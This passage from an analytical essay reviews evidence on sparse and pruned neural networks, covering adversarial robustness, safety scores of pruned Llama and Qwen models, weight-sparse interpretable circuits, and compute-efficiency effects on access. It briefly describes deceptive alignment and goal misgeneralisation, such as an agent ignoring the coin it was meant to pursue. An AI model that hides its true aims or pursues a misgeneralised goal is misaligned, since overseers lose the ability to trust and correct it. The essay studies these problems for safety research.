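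Even so, some sparse networks resist attacks better than dense ones. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), a paper on networks that learn by trial and error, cites earlier experiments in which lottery tickets beat the original network under attack at up to about 96% sparsity. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), an image network with 80% sparsity beat its dense counterpart at nearly every attack strength on two image datasets.

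These results show that high sparsity and adversarial robustness are compatible, but not that sparsity causes robustness. The method in *Domain-Aware Pruning* selects weights that work across different styles of image, which may account for some of the gain. The attacks also used only five or ten steps to search for a harmful change, so a longer search could give a different result.

*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) points out that pruning by weight size ignores adversarial robustness. Other researchers use "robust pruning" methods, which learn which connections matter under attack and then continue adversarial training on the sparse network. This resembles the lesson of DASH that a pruned network more reliably has a desired property when that property helps decide which weights stay.

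### Pruned language models

Researchers have been asking for some years whether pruning preserves more than accuracy. Chen and colleagues studied this question for lottery tickets in *Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?* (2022), and Hong and colleagues studied it for compressed language models in *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024). The newer tests of language models mostly count against premise 3.

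In *UniComp*, Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with two common methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. They then measured how much of each original score remained, with 100 meaning no change. The safety scores cover refusing harmful requests, resisting attempts to get around those refusals, and not refusing harmless requests. The robustness scores cover noisy and unfamiliar text.

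| Model and pruning method | Safety | Fairness | Robustness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 100.7 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 88.7 |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 100.9 | 70.9 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 76.7 | 58.2 | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 78.3 | 67.1 | 96.2 | 96.6 |

Pruning left Llama's safety intact but lowered Qwen's safety score by more than a fifth. A developer could easily miss this, because how well a model kept its general abilities had almost no correlation with how well it kept its safety (−0.04 across 17 combinations of model and compression method). The correlations for fairness and privacy were weak and not statistically significant.

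*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss of robustness. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.6% before pruning and about 61% after the mildest pruning. Its score fell to 47.3% when Wanda was used to remove two weights from every group of four.

That last model's fairness score doubled, from 36.0% to 72.0%, while its ethics score dropped from 81.3% to 59.6%. The fairness gain is probably not a real improvement. Much smaller unpruned models also get high fairness scores (70.8% for a Llama model with one billion weights), so a model may score higher partly because it is less capable.

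Lin and colleagues advise against pruning and recommend quantisation, which keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. They found that a quantised model with 1.5 billion weights scored about 64% overall, while four models trained with 0.5 billion weights or fewer scored between 45% and 52%. This result favours compressing a larger model over training a small one, which challenges Burkholz's argument about access. But the small models were dense, so the comparison does not test sparse training.

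These experiments also do not test the kind of network that Burkholz wants to build. Wanda and SparseGPT prune an existing model without retraining it afterwards, and Wanda takes only 41 seconds to prune Llama-3.1-8B. The poor results therefore fit her view that simply pruning existing architectures is not enough. However, retraining does not always fix the problem. *UniComp* also includes two versions of Llama that developers had cut to about half the original size and then trained to imitate the original. They kept only 84 to 86% of the original's safety score and 69 to 75% of its fairness score.

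The choice of data matters here too. Both pruning methods decide which weights to remove by running the model on sample text, usually from the web. When von Rad and colleagues used maths and science questions instead, the pruned Llama's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 36.9% to 55%, compared with 76.8% for the unpruned model.

Removing half the weights is also close to the limit for such methods. According to *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026), LLaMA-2-13B rapidly gets worse at predicting text when simple methods prune it beyond 60% sparsity. Image networks can work well at 90% sparsity if they become sparse during training. The level at which sparsity starts to do harm therefore depends on the task, the method and whether the remaining weights can adapt.

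### Whether small size makes remedies cheaper

Under premise 2, sparsity saves computation in methods such as adversarial training. The saving is large in principle, since a network at 90% sparsity needs about a tenth of the multiplications if its layers are equally sparse. But ordinary graphics processors usually still perform the multiplications by zero. In *UniComp*, removing half of Llama's weights wherever they were least important increased its speed by only about 2% and saved no memory. Wu and colleagues simulated sparsity with masks and describe their savings as theoretical.

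Llama ran about 1.7 times as fast when two of every four weights were zero, a regular pattern that some processors can exploit. But in Lin and colleagues' tests, this pattern damaged its robustness the most, and pruning to it with Wanda reduced the model's accuracy on school maths problems to 4.4%. The arithmetic behind premise 2 is therefore sound, but for now it is hard to turn into safeguards that need less computation, at least for language models that developers prune after training.

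Hossain and colleagues also applied DASH to bone marrow data with 529 genes. Each gene influenced all 529 in the dense network but only 54 on average in DASH's network, which had the same prediction error. SparseFlow's network was almost as sparse (94% against 96%), but each gene still influenced 123 on average. DASH's network would be easier to interpret, partly because a biologist would have far fewer relations to check, although no reference experiments exist for these data to show how many of those relations are real.

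## How her reasons compare with those of AI safety researchers

A biologist would read DASH's network to learn about genes, while many AI safety researchers want networks that are easier to read so they can learn about the networks themselves. There are therefore four separate reasons for wanting sparsity: lower cost, wider access, insight into whatever the network models, and insight into the network's own computation.

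Burkholz gives the first three reasons. She comes closest to the fourth where the SPARSE-ML description mentions interpretability, but the insights her group promises there are into "problems". A conference post about her June 2025 keynote, which the Relational Machine Learning Lab reproduces on its website, also praises her approach for making it possible to infer *biological* processes.

Researchers on APHELEIA, a visual modelling project that the European Research Council also funds, have similar aims. They want models that are "more robust, interpretable, and efficient" and need less data, according to CORDIS's *Trainable ML models for visual modelling*. Their objections to huge models are nearly the same as Burkholz's: the models are often built by large corporations, take a lot of computing power, are hard to interpret, and can be disrupted by small changes in the data.

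APHELEIA's researchers build existing knowledge into their models and favour simple, stable solutions, but unlike Burkholz, they do not make sparse weights central to their remedy. CORDIS's *Reconciling Classical and Modern (Deep) Machine Learning for Real-World Applications* lists the project's results up to February 2026, including a statistical foundation for a popular way of restoring images and a model of the noise in telescope pictures that helps astronomers find faint planets. The team also published guidelines for distilling large vision models into compact ones, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation has the same drawback for access as pruning.

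### Reading a language model's own computation

The fourth reason matters to safety researchers because a model can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that behavioural safety measures can fail against deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a network produce a behaviour, and they call such a set of connected parts a circuit. In an ordinary language model, the circuit for a simple task can include hundreds of components with intertwined effects.

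In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to prevent this tangle by training transformers to predict Python code with most of their weights set to zero. After every training step, the researchers zeroed all but the largest weights in each layer's matrices. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They then devised 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one, replacing the output of everything outside the circuit with its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

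One circuit determines whether quoted text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early unit responds to an opening mark of either kind, and a second unit is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the quotation. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

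Another circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average shrinks as the text grows. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them average 0.2 over 10 positions but only 0.05 over 40. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An extremely sparse network was therefore easy to fool, and the researchers worked out how by reading its circuit. Being able to find a weakness this way is a real benefit, but it is different from the robustness claimed in premise 3.

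Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models that give them clean circuits need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. In a related post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the need for special training a downside that they "put up with". Burkholz's first reason for sparsity, by contrast, is that it reduces computation.

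Setting more weights to zero in a network of fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the network while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. The best models in this research are therefore sparse but large, whereas Burkholz wants sparsity in order to make models small.

So far, the method is also hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing readability. The team interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent roughly a day on each. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Gao's 2025 Alignment Forum post of the same title, wrote that circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than a few units. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between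 the two, and focusing on a narrow subject such as deception. Their first tests of the bridges covered only quotation marks and line endings.

Even a small, readable circuit can misrepresent how the model works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. One task was completing sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ..." with "him" or "her". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, in which a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or choosing the opposite of the second's. On sentences with two male or two female names, the full model gave the right answer 81% of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. But many of the extracted circuits almost always got these sentences wrong.

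Drori blames the search for circuits rather than sparse training, and says setting unused parts to zero instead of their average value may have made the problem worse. More encouragingly for sparse training, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one by one, far more than in dense models.

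In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) used less computation by modifying existing models. They made attention sparse without requiring any weights to be zero. As a transformer processes a text, each attention head calculates how much every token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the tokens before it. Normally, all these links between tokens carry at least a little information. The researchers gave each link a gate that opens or shuts depending on the two tokens. They then trained the model to shut as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction error below a fixed limit. The pressure to shut gates grew while the error was under the limit and eased when it went over.

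OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, needed only 0.44% of its attention links after this training. Its prediction error rose from 2.24 to 2.287, so the probability it typically gives to the correct next token fell from about 10.6% to 10.2%. Draye and colleagues' description of the original performance as preserved is therefore nearly true. Across several tasks on OLMo and the smaller GPT-2, the circuits that explained 90% of the models' preference for the right answer had between 5.4 and 97 times fewer links. To copy a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads instead of 61.

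This is more practical than training a weight-sparse model, but it simplifies only one part of the network. The researchers traced the remaining parts in GPT-2 with cross-layer transcoders, which approximate those parts in more readable terms. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that such tools can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single steps that gives the same answers. Dense models may also need less changing than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's ordinary neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features researchers usually extract with an additional network.

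| | DASH | Gao and colleagues | Draye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes zero | most weights | most weights | most attention links |
| Does the pattern change with the input? | no | no | yes |
| What the map should match | gene regulation in cells | the model's own computation | the model's own computation |
| Main check | laboratory experiments | disable the rest of the model and see if the behaviour remains | disable the rest of the model and see if the behaviour remains |

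Finding a readable circuit is therefore different from recovering a gene network. SparseFlow's breast cancer map failed to describe real cells, but it correctly shows which genes influence which others *in the model*. A circuit only has to match the model, so a safety researcher has no outside reference like DASH's prior knowledge.

### A robust model can have the wrong goal

Some of Burkholz's premises bear on safety. If sparse networks cope better with noise (premise 3), they should cause fewer accidents when a sensor fails or a scan is blurred. If safeguards need fewer resources in small networks (premise 2), developers may use more of them. But neither premise concerns what a system is trying to achieve.

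An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows the difference. An agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts a similar case in which agents learned to collect keys for opening chests. They kept collecting every key even when there were twice as many keys as chests.

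Suppose the coin agent reaches the end of 95 out of 100 levels when the picture is clear, but only 60 when it is noisy or an attacker has altered it. Its developers then make the agent robust, so that it reaches the end of 95 in all these conditions. Under noise or attack, it now collects 35 more coins if the coin is at the end of each level, but runs to the wrong place 35 more times if the coin is somewhere else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same point about planning: an agent that predicts the world better may pursue a wrong goal more competently.

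Pruning could even remove the intended goal. Suppose that in the toy network with eight weights, input *a* signals a coin ahead and *b* signals the end of the level. The two always match during training, so the network does equally well with either. Pruning might remove the connections from *a*, and no test on familiar levels would reveal the loss. Developers could use prior knowledge to protect those connections, as DASH does, but only if they knew in advance that the connections mattered. This is only a possibility, and Burkholz does not discuss it.

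*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that image classifiers made robust to small, deliberate changes in images can still draw the boundaries between categories very differently from people. The study concerns categories, though, and classifiers don't pursue goals as the coin agent does.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem wrong goals are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for goal misgeneralisation as weak and the concept as poorly defined. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), no known example comes close to the kind of failure that would cause a catastrophe, and many examples involve very simple systems. Even if wrong goals turn out to be rare, robustness tests are not suited to finding them.

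### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Small models could also reduce these risks by taking over work that people would otherwise give to a powerful general system. A model that only predicts gene activity has little opportunity to pursue a harmful goal. But people value general models partly because they can handle requests nobody planned for, whereas a specialised model needs someone to choose the task, collect the data and train it. Burkholz's claim to Michely about domain-specific performance is narrower, since a network can do better in its own domain without replacing a chatbot. detektor.fm goes further in its notice, asking how smaller models can reduce dependence on the big technology companies. To do that, small models would have to replace large ones in at least some uses.

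Cheaper training would not necessarily make the largest models smaller either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an *access effect*, by which more people can afford a given ability, from a *performance effect*, by which everyone gets more for the same money. Suppose training a model with a certain ability takes 100 units of computing, and a university has 10 units and a company has 1,000. If training becomes ten times as efficient, the university can train that model for the first time. But the company, which still has a hundred times the university's resources, can now train a model that would previously have taken 10,000 units.

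Companies may also spend more on computing as methods become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, argues that efficiency makes such spending more worthwhile and so raises the total. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that researchers have historically needed large amounts of computing to develop and test the biggest algorithmic advances. The firms that Burkholz wants others to catch up with may therefore be the first to make such advances.

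However, her case for access does not require full equality. She wants access because the technology "is changing the way we live". One can extend this into a safety argument, though she does not do so herself. If only a few firms can develop AI, hardly anyone else can check them. A university that can train its own models can investigate how training produces a fault and test a company's claims about it, even if the company has a stronger model.

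The same effect also spreads dangerous abilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This is a problem for rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Suppose a rule covers models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and a new model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶. Even at the lower rate, someone could train an equally capable model a year later with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the rule would not cover it.

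Burkholz's group has contributed little to this trend so far, since its methods have not yet made it cheaper to train a large language model. If the group succeeds, the benefits and dangers of wider access will depend on what people train. A map of gene regulation is mainly useful to biologists, so there are strong reasons to share the means of making one. In drug design, another field that the group names, a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous could help someone find a poison as well as avoid one. Such a model could be too small to be covered by any rule based on computing power, so governments would have to regulate it by what it can do.
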